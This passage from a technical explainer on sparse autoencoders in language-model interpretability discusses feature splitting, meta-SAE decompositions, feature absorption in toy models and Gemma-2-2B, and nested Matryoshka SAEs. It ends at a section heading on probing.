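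*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, tests whether a large enough SAE finds the model's basic units. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, the researchers moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, they call the latent "novel". If the error rises, they call it a "reconstruction latent". In that case, the smaller SAE already represents much of the same information, so the stitched SAE includes it twice.

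Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They linked the remaining latents to similar ones in the smaller SAE and swapped each connected group as a whole. This let them convert a small SAE into a larger one step by step.

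In a comparison of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents were novel, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity with it of about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed text containing the phrase unusually badly. The smaller SAE is therefore incomplete, because it misses features that the larger one captures. Swapping in the larger SAE's reconstruction latents almost always lowered the L0, as one would expect if it also splits features the smaller SAE already has.

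However, a reconstruction latent can contain new information. Suppose the small SAE represents only $p$ and the large one has a latent for the whole comma, $p + c$. The cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.71, just above the threshold, so the comma latent counts as a reconstruction latent even though the small SAE doesn't represent $c$. If the large SAE had kept $p$ and added a separate latent for $c$, that latent would have a similarity of zero and count as novel. The share of novel latents therefore depends partly on whether the larger SAE keeps a separate latent for the parent.

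Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents in one had a close match in the other. The remaining 6% did not, so the dictionary is probably not quite unique. The research group EleutherAI compared SAEs trained from different random seeds and suggests that absorption contributes to such differences, because several ways of absorbing a feature can give a similar loss. How much the dictionaries differ may depend on the type of SAE.

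### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations from text. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask (2024), who introduced the method in *Showing SAE latents are not atomic using meta-SAEs*, give the decomposition of a latent for Albert Einstein:

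| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

In the punctuation example, a meta-SAE could recover $p$ as the part that the decoder directions for commas, full stops and question marks share. But a meta-SAE finds whatever directions many latents have in common, so some components are associated with a latent's concept without being more general than it. For example, the components of a latent for Einstein include scientists, a category he belongs to, but also electricity, which is only a related topic. Similarly, the components of a latent for the Android operating system include Californian cities.

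Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents, then asked it to pick a latent out of five options using the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random latents. GPT-4o-mini had also based its description of each meta-latent on the latents that use it, which could include the one to be identified.

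The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from exact. Its meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. One can therefore approximate many specific latents as sums of broader ones, but the broader ones may not be the model's basic units. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask say they would not be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an equally small SAE.

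Splitting also shows up in these decompositions. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, one latent for "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, that latent split into seven. The latent for "talk" as a noun kept the original meta-latent and added one for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence added one for commands. The researchers suspect that this apparent pattern of a parent plus refinements is largely a product of their training data. They trained this meta-SAE on SAEs of eight sizes, so directions that recur across sizes appeared more often and were more likely to get their own meta-latent.

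### Is any level the right one?

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of detail and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. In their tests on eight data sets, the accuracy of a probe using a single latent did not consistently rise or fall with SAE size. Chanin and colleagues also don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because separate latents for "l" and "L" are more useful than a single latent for some purposes.

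On another reading, the model uses particular levels, and the SAE's training objective discards some of them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term favours the split dictionary whether or not the model uses a "punctuation mark" feature. The uneven results across dictionary sizes fit this reading too, because different general latents could disappear at different sizes.

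If the training objective causes splitting, changing it should restore general latents. *C²R* (2026) adds a loss term that encourages an SAE to use the same latents consistently across samples, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Nested training, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the others, is also meant to reduce splitting and absorption. If either method works, the activations don't force an SAE to split features. The model still may not use the restored general latents, since one objective can favour general latents as arbitrarily as another favours specific ones.

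Some splitting may have nothing to do with levels. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that accurate reconstruction requires splitting if a feature occupies more dimensions than the number of latents that may fire together. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle, as the days of the week do in some models. If only one latent may fire at a time, keeping the squared error below 1% everywhere takes 32 latents, each covering a small arc. If two may fire, three latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The number of latents in the first case depends only on the permitted error, even though they would look like specific versions of a general concept.

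Another possible test is whether a latent persists as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches the latents of each SAE with those of every larger one. But its example of cats and dogs shows that a general feature can fail this test by disappearing at one dictionary size and returning at a larger one, even though the data haven't changed. A dictionary with one latent uses it for both animals. With two latents, it has "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so neither fires on both animals. With three, it has "pet", "cat" and "dog", and "pet" fires on both.

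Similar decoder directions can't settle the question either. The directions for commas and full stops may be similar because both contain a general punctuation feature, or, as Bricken and colleagues suggest, because specific features with similar effects on the model's predictions have similar directions. Deciding between these explanations requires intervening on the model. One could estimate the direction that commas and full stops share, then remove it from the activations of question marks. If the model uses a general feature, it should stop treating the question mark as punctuation but still distinguish it from other marks by the rest of its activation. Adding the direction to the activations of an ordinary word should make the model treat that word as punctuation. If the direction works only for the marks used to estimate it, the general latent was only a summary of more specific features.

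The model might also use both levels. Then no single level of detail would be the right one, and an SAE that had only the specific latents would lack the general feature. The dictionary $p$, $c$, $s$, $q$ contains both levels and could in principle be unique, complete and atomic. The stitching and meta-SAE results are therefore evidence that SAEs don't find canonical units, but not evidence that no such units exist. Leask and colleagues leave that question open.

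Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tried a related intervention on GPT-2 small. Their SAE had one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and replacing the first with the second changed Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. When they instead removed three of the Tokyo latent's meta-latents and added one from Paris, the language changed to French and the currency to the euro, but the city stayed in Japan. So at least some parts of a specific latent's direction have separate effects on the model. But the researchers found this set of meta-latents by trying every combination, some of the changes were marginal, and they could not edit other combinations of attributes. One of the meta-latents that changed Tokyo's country to France stood for words ending in "-us", which has no clear connection with the country.

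## Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent fires on them and its decoder direction already includes the general direction. For example, an SAE might have a latent that seems to represent "punctuation mark" because it fires on semicolons, full stops and question marks, but it doesn't fire on commas. The SAE still reconstructs commas correctly because the comma latent's decoder direction includes the punctuation direction.

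Feature splitting leaves latents that are each easy to describe, such as one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L", whereas absorption leaves a general latent with exceptions that its name does not suggest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have latents of their own. Such exceptions are easy to overlook because examining the texts on which a latent fires can reveal tokens where it fires wrongly, but not tokens it misses. Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to catch every case of a behaviour such as deception.

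### How sparsity favours absorption

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $p$ represents "punctuation mark" and $c$ represents what distinguishes a comma. A comma has the activation $p + c$. In this example, a semicolon has no direction of its own, so its activation is $p$.

As in the feature splitting example, reconstructing a comma with separate latents for $p$ and $c$ incurs an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the decoder direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ reduces the penalty to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the number of active latents from two to one. Here, though, the SAE also has to keep a latent for $p$, because no other latent represents semicolons.

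The saving depends on keeping the punctuation latent off when a comma appears. The encoder directions $p - c$ for the punctuation latent and $\sqrt{2}\,c$ for the comma latent achieve this:

| Token | Activation $x$ | Punctuation latent, $(p - c) \cdot x$ | Comma latent, $\sqrt{2}\,c \cdot x$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon | $p$ | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Comma | $p + c$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | $\sqrt{2}$ | $p + c$ |

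Absorption therefore makes the encoder and decoder differ. The punctuation latent still adds exactly $p$ when it fires, but its encoder subtracts $c$. The comma latent's decoder adds both $c$ and $p$, although its encoder responds only to $c$. A researcher who compared decoder directions with the model's punctuation direction would find a perfect match and miss the absorption.

In a sample with 12,000 punctuation marks, 5,000 of them commas, the two latents would fire 17,000 times in total without absorption and 12,000 times with it. The punctuation latent would still fire only on punctuation, but it would detect 58% of the marks.

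Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also favours every intermediate step. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with $p - \delta c$ as the parent's encoder direction and $c + \delta p$ as the child's decoder direction. On a comma, the parent latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child latent the value 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the L1 cost is $2 - \delta$ and so falls from 2 to 1. It ends at 1 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. If its length stays at one, the cost is

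$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which also falls throughout, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. The proof compares only SAEs with weights of this form. It shows that absorption has a lower loss than separate latents for parent and child, but not that training always arrives at it.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they limit the number of active latents, which can have the same effect. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on artificial data with twelve features. Ten were independent, each present on 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, present on 40% of inputs, and its child, present on 60% of those. An average input contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents the SAE could use. With absorption, an average of 1.9 latents per input is enough, and the SAE learned to absorb the parent. The experiment does not show whether it would have done so with enough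 active latents for all the features.

### Absorption in toy models

In their main toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues tested whether absorption depends on the hierarchy itself. Their artificial data set had four features, present on 25%, 5%, 5% and 5% of inputs. The features were represented by orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions and had a fixed strength of 1. The SAE had four latents, enough for each feature to have its own. When the features were independent, every latent matched one feature in both its encoder and its decoder.

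The researchers then made one of the rare features a child of the common one, keeping it at 5% of inputs. The child's latent now added the sum of both features, and the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, so it missed a fifth of the parent's cases. The latents for the two independent features still matched them perfectly. The feature frequencies and dictionary size had not changed, so the cause must be the child's dependence on the parent. In one run, an input with both features activated a single latent at 1.42, almost exactly the predicted $\sqrt{2}$.

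**Partial absorption.** A single latent for "comma" adds $p$ and $c$ in a fixed ratio, so it can't reconstruct every comma if the strength of $p$ varies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent fired weakly on some of the inputs with the child:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Value of parent latent | Value of child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
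| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

If the child latent's decoder direction has length one, these values imply that the child latent adds the parent direction at a strength of about 0.78 whenever it fires. The parent latent then adds only what is missing, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 nothing is missing, so the parent latent is off. The parent latent's value on these inputs therefore no longer measures how strongly the parent is present. This pattern differs from soft absorption, in which a parent latent weakens as its child fires more strongly.

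Absorption can occur even if the child feature sometimes appears without its parent. In another experiment, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5%. The parent latent's value was 1.00 when the parent appeared alone and 0.67 when the child was also present.

The loss explains why exceptions limit absorption. If a child appears alone, a child latent that includes the parent's direction adds something that isn't in the activation. With the weights from the proof, this causes a squared error of $\delta^2$. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs with both features and $p_{01}$ the share with only the child. Weighing the error against the L1 saving gives the best degree of absorption as

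$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, a child that appears with its parent 95% of the time gives $\delta = 0.95$, while one that does so half the time gives only 0.05. A stronger penalty should therefore increase absorption. In a toy model with 95% overlap, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 did silence the parent latent completely whenever both features were present.

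Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder, so one possible remedy is to tie the weights, making each latent use the same direction for both. An encoder direction of $p - c$ would then force the decoder direction to be $p - c$ too, and the SAE would reconstruct semicolons wrongly. In the toy model with four features, an SAE with tied weights recovered all of them despite the hierarchy. A tied SAE also recovered ten features squeezed into nine dimensions, but its reconstructions were no longer perfect, because tying the weights prevents the encoder from adjusting to reduce interference between overlapping features. These experiments didn't extend to language models, where the loss of accuracy could be larger.

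### The letter S and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a word's first letter, because it is a general feature with exact labels. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new words, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

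For each letter, they selected the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE did as well as the probe. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

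The clearest example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S and detects such words with an F1 of 0.81. However, it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects that word's first letter and the model can name it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085's value on "short" is about five times latent 6510's usual value, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

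The researchers then ablated each latent on "short". Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's score for "S", relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

This doesn't yet show that the S direction is responsible. Latent 1085 also contains other information about the word "short", and the model might use that to work out the spelling. To test this, the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction. If $d$ is the decoder direction and $w$ the probe direction, both of length one, the remainder is

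$$d' = d - (d \cdot w)\,w.$$

When the ablation removed everything the latent contributes except its S component, it no longer had a significant effect. The S component makes up only about 1.4% of the squared length of $d$, but it accounts for the latent's influence on the answer. The model therefore represents and uses the first letter of "short", even though latent 6510 does not fire on that word.

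Absorption may also make latents less reliable for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different letter by switching off the correct letter's latent and switching on another letter's. This worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would cause such failures, because switching off latent 6510 does nothing on a word where it is already off. The researchers don't report whether the words where the change failed were the absorbed ones.

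### The absorption rate

The absorption rate is the share of the words a probe classifies correctly on which absorption has occurred. Chanin and colleagues calculate it for each letter as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse probe and the 0.03 threshold used to count splits. If the letter has split into uppercase and lowercase latents, both count as main latents, so a clean split doesn't count as absorption.
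2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

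They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0. The cosine threshold excludes little, because even random directions in a space of this size have cosines of around 0.02. It is meant to avoid ablating obviously irrelevant latents, so the main evidence for absorption is the ablation effect.

Chanin and colleagues think the rate is an underestimate. It misses cases in which several latents share the letter's direction, because none of them has a clear lead over the others. It also misses partial absorption, because a main latent that fires even weakly counts as working.

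The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because at around layer 18 the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will produce the answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position hardly changes the output, whether or not absorption has occurred. One can instead calculate, without ablation, what share of the activation's projection on the probe comes from each latent, but this doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

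Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher in those with wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. A wide dictionary has room for more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the letter's direction.

Zhang and colleagues used the projection method to measure absorption in their 36 SAEs, all at layer 12. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the absorption rate, averaged over the 26 letters, was 22 to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. In all TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, this average was at most 2.4%.

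An SAE can have a low absorption rate and still have poor letter latents. In the ReLU SAEs, the rate never exceeded 7.8%, but in the sparsest of them the main latents fired on as little as 9% of a letter's words. These SAEs had no latent that represented the letter, and no other latent fired in place of the main ones on the words they missed.

Raising the L0 doesn't solve absorption either, because it makes the latents less precise. In the widest TopK SAEs with an L0 of 40, 80% of the words that activated a letter's main latent started with that letter. This fell to 42% at an L0 of 160 and 16% at 640. A narrow dictionary has less absorption but is more prone to feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features into one latent. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE won't eliminate absorption. Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective instead.

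Small differences in absorption between SAEs may not be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues took two of their thresholds from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two of SAEBench's other measures were unfit for use and that the rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

### Are the absorbing latents children?

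The derivation assumes that the absorbing latent represents a child of the general feature, as "short" is a child of "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't what happens in trained SAEs. They found 7,067 absorbing latents, which they define as latents that carry a letter's direction in place of the main latents on at least three test words. They counted an absorbing latent as below the letter's main latent if the main latent fired on at least 70% of the absorbing latent's words. None met this criterion, and in 99.99% of cases neither latent lay below the other. About half of the words on which the absorbing latents fired didn't start with the letter.

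The incomparability is weak evidence against a hierarchy, because absorption can produce it. Once a comma latent has stopped the punctuation latent from firing on commas, the pair also fails the activation coverage condition that Cao and colleagues require. The test compares the absorbing latent with what is left of the parent latent, not with the parent feature. The result wasn't inevitable, though, because a latent that takes over only three words could still lie below the main latent if the main latent fired on all the other words the absorbing latent fires on.

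The share of a latent's words that don't start with the letter is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on where the main latent fires. In one TopK SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 test words. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and the "st" latent mentioned earlier accounted for 306 of those. Only 56% of the words that latent fires on start with S. Another absorbing latent fires on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". The last two don't contain an L, so the latent can't represent a child of "starts with L".

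Some of the other words may fall under the parent feature, since the main latents for letters also respond to a letter near the start of a word. The "st" latent's other words include "isStatic" and "estanding", where S is the second letter. Counting them as exceptions therefore overstates how often the "st" latent fires outside the feature that its parent latent represents. One could train a probe for "S near the start" and check which of the absorbing latents' words it classifies as positive.

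Zhang and colleagues also found that in a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had around 79 absorbing latents, each of which typically took over about 1% of the words that the main latent missed. This is consistent with a hierarchy, because "starts with S" has thousands of words as its children, and a latent for one word can take over only that word and its variants. In a narrower dictionary, one latent can take over much more, as the "st" latent did.

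Another of their results fits the hierarchical explanation well. They took latents for which at least half of the words they fire on start with a given letter, and measured how often the letter's main latent fired alongside them. In the TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, this happened 41% of the time at an L0 of 40 and 91% of the time at an L0 of 160. One would expect this if a strict limit on active latents keeps parent latents from firing alongside their real children. The 99% figure at an L0 of 640 is weaker evidence, because the main latent at that L0 fired on at least half the words for each of about nine different letters.

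The disagreement may partly reflect which layers the researchers studied. Latent 1085, the original example, is at layer 3 and fires on variants of the written word "short", all of which start with S, so it is a child of "starts with S" in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues studied only layer 12, where the model has had more opportunity to combine words that share a meaning across languages. They didn't test whether the absorbing latents at layer 3 also fire on words that don't start with the relevant letter.

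They also found that the main latent's encoder often works differently from the one in the derivation, whose response to a comma is exactly zero. They looked at words on which a more specific latent fired and the letter's main latent didn't. In TopK SAEs with $k = 20$, the main latent's encoder response was still positive on 85 to 96% of these words, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. The main latent stayed off because other latents had larger responses, and a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest. Its encoder therefore doesn't need to cancel the child exactly to keep the parent off.

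The encoder directions of the two latents were also nearly orthogonal, whereas $p - c$ and $c$ in the derivation have a cosine similarity of −0.71. This conflict is smaller if the parent has many children. If the parent's encoder subtracted 79 orthogonal children equally, its cosine similarity with each would be only $-1/\sqrt{80}$, or about −0.11.

The findings refute the claim that absorbing latents are always children, and therefore the claim that absorption requires a hierarchy, but they don't refute the explanation by sparsity. In the toy model, a hierarchy was enough to cause absorption when independent features were not, and absorption can also lower the loss when features only partly overlap. But if only 56% of a feature's cases fall under the supposed parent, the formula above gives $\delta = 0.06$ at $\lambda = 0.1$, far too little to keep the parent latent from activating. The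 formula doesn't apply directly to the SAE with the "st" latent, which has no L1 penalty. In that SAE, letting the "st" latent carry the S direction frees a place for another latent, and this benefit may outweigh some error on words that contain "st" but don't start with S.

### From spelling to meaning

It isn't clear how far results about spelling apply to pairs such as "comma" and "punctuation mark", because both groups used only tokens made up of English letters.

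Absorbing latents may look less like children when the general features are first letters than they would in a hierarchy of concepts. A word's first letter has little to do with its meaning, so latents such as the one for "home" and its translations aren't confined to one letter. A latent for commas could fire on the commas of several scripts, but they would all be punctuation marks. Latents for specific concepts should therefore fire only on instances of a general concept more often than latents for words fire only on words with the same first letter.

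Training may also favor absorption more strongly for commas, because the L1 saving is proportional to how often the child occurs. Commas are a large share of punctuation marks, while "short" is a tiny share of the words that start with S, so a punctuation latent that lost its commas would lose a far larger share of its cases than latent 6510 lost with "short".

Zhang and colleagues included some hierarchies of meaning, with word lists such as weekdays and months grouped under broader concepts such as "time". For each list and each group, they considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of its words and chose the one that fired on the fewest words overall. In 60% of the list-group pairs, neither latent fired on all the words the other fired on, compared with 13% when they replaced the list with a random part of the group.

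This shows that hierarchies of meaning don't simply carry over to an SAE's latents, but it doesn't measure absorption. Across the kinds of hierarchy tested, including spelling, the general latent still covered the more specific concept in 78 to 98% of cases. The mismatch arose mainly because the specific latent also fired on other words. However, the method selects only general latents that cover at least 70% of the group, so it would miss a general latent that had lost most of its cases to absorption.

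Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, examine families of concepts from WordNet, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", but they use "absorption" for a different outcome. In their sense, the parent and its children collapse into one shared direction, so the specific concepts lose their separate latents. They assume a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent and $k$ children present at once, with $\alpha$ for the size of what distinguishes each child. A single shared latent is then cheaper than separate latents for the children if

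$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

Comparing the losses directly gives the same result as the formula. Separate latents add $\lambda k$ to the loss, while a shared latent adds $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2$ for each child. A token is normally only one punctuation mark, so $k = 1$ and the shared latent has the higher loss at any penalty. If the dictionary has room for a comma latent, using a general punctuation latent instead would add error without reducing the number of active latents.

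## Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries

In an ordinary SAE, a punctuation latent can stay off on commas without making the reconstruction worse, because the comma latent adds the punctuation direction itself. Matryoshka SAEs train several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each contained in the next. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. If a small dictionary contains the punctuation latent but not the comma latent, it reconstructs commas badly unless the punctuation latent fires on them.

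### One loss for each prefix

Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes, the largest of which is the full width. The first $m$ latents form a prefix. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

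The last term is a standard auxiliary loss that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same value $f_i(x)$ in every prefix that includes it. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width, the formula describes an ordinary SAE. Versions that use an L1 penalty add it separately for each prefix.

Take the example from the previous section, in which a semicolon has the activation $p$ and a comma has $p + c$. Suppose an SAE has a punctuation latent followed by a comma latent, with prefixes of one and two latents and an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. On a comma, the costs are:

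| Cost on a comma | Both latents fire | Comma latent absorbs the punctuation direction |
|---|---|---|
| First latent only: error | 1 | 2 |
| First latent only: penalty | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both latents: error | 0 | 0 |
| Both latents: penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.30 | 2.14 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the loss with both latents available, which favors absorption by 0.14 to 0.20. In the Matryoshka SAE, if the punctuation latent doesn't fire on a comma, the first prefix doesn't reconstruct the comma at all, and the extra error is far larger than the reduction in loss from absorption.

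Nesting discourages absorption only if some prefix includes the punctuation latent but not the comma latent. If the smallest prefix has 2,048 latents and both are among them, every prefix contains both, and the incentive for absorption is the same as without nesting.

Bussmann and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the prefix sizes. With fixed prefixes, the researcher sets the sizes before training. With random prefixes, the training program draws new sizes at each step from a truncated Pareto distribution, so a boundary can fall between any two latents, though it seldom falls between close neighbours in the order. In tests on SAEs with about 16,000 latents, the two methods performed similarly, though random prefixes did slightly worse on two measures. Random sizes may also complicate training across several processors, so the researchers used fixed prefixes for their largest experiment.

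### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name "Matryoshka SAE" for a different method, which nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. Every reconstruction can use any latent in the dictionary. For each input, training reconstructs the activation from the single strongest latent, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on up to the full width, and adds up the errors, weighting them either equally or more heavily for reconstructions with fewer latents.

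If the SAE may use only one latent on a comma, separate latents for $p$ and $c$ leave an error of 1, while a single latent for $p + c$ leaves none. The strictest sparsity level therefore favours the combined latent, which displaces the parent. This suggests that the strongest latents may not represent coarse concepts, although the researchers expect them to, with weaker latents adding detail. In a nested dictionary, the smallest prefix has too few latents to give every specific concept its own, so it favours latents that help on many tokens.

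As evidence of a hierarchy, Zaigrajew and colleagues report that reconstructions of CLIP's embeddings keep improving as one adds latents in order of strength. But the strongest latent on an input may be very specific, and none of the metrics they define measures absorption. They aimed for a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. The version that gives more weight to the sparser levels left under 1% of the variance unexplained, but it used about 17% of its 6,144 latents on an image. That is roughly 1,050 latents, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding.

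### A toy tree and a children's-story model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested nested dictionaries on artificial data similar to that in *A is for Absorption*. The features formed a tree in which a child could be present only if its parent was, and each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. Both the ordinary SAE and the Matryoshka SAE had 20 latents, one for each feature.

In the ordinary SAE, a parent's latent did not activate when one of its children was present, and the decoder directions of parents and children overlapped heavily. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active, and each decoder direction closely matched one true feature, with small traces of others. The comparison somewhat favors the Matryoshka SAE, because training adjusted its sparsity penalty to reach the true average of 1.23 features per input, a number nobody knows for a language model.

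The second experiment used the TinyStories model, where the general latent for female words often fails to fire on "Lily" in an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity. It had a latent for "Lily", another for "Sue" and a general one for female names that fired on both. The general latent therefore fired on "Lily" in a dictionary about 25 times the size of the one where it had first failed to. This is a single example that the researchers picked by hand, so it doesn't show how often nesting preserves a general latent.

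### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The largest experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They trained five of these SAEs, with L0 values from 20 to 320, and compared them with six other types of SAE. All had the same training data in the same order. The closest comparison is BatchTopK, because the Matryoshka SAEs use the same rule for choosing active latents and differ only in the nested loss. At an L0 of 40, the two compare as follows:

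| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in absorption. The small loss in reconstruction is also expected, because absorption lets an SAE represent an input with fewer active latents, and the Matryoshka SAE has less absorption.

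The researchers also fed the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its predictions worsened. At larger L0 values, the Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others, despite their less accurate reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents capture more of what the model uses. But the test replaces the whole activation, so it can't show that the model uses any particular latent.

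Wider dictionaries usually make absorption worse. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while the other SAE types tested often got worse. Training a Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE.

The number of prefixes affects the balance between general latents and accurate reconstruction. An SAE with three prefixes preserved the model's predictions better than one with five but had more absorption. Increasing the number from five to ten reduced absorption slightly, but it made the predictions considerably worse and the latents harder to interpret.

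The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also had less in common with each other. Bussmann and colleagues took an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 36,864 latents, and trained meta-SAEs to decompose their decoder directions into shared parts. These parts explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary SAE's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. We would expect a lower figure if fewer specific latents carried a copy of their parent's direction. But 42% is still a lot, and the measure doesn't distinguish copies of a parent's direction from other overlap.

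Nesting made no clear difference on a chess-playing model, where researchers know which board features the SAE should find. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features about as well as four other types of SAE at an L0 below 150, and somewhat worse above it. The researchers attribute the decline to the model's activations having only 512 dimensions. The board features also might not form a hierarchy, in which case nesting would have been little help.

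### Probing and concept removal

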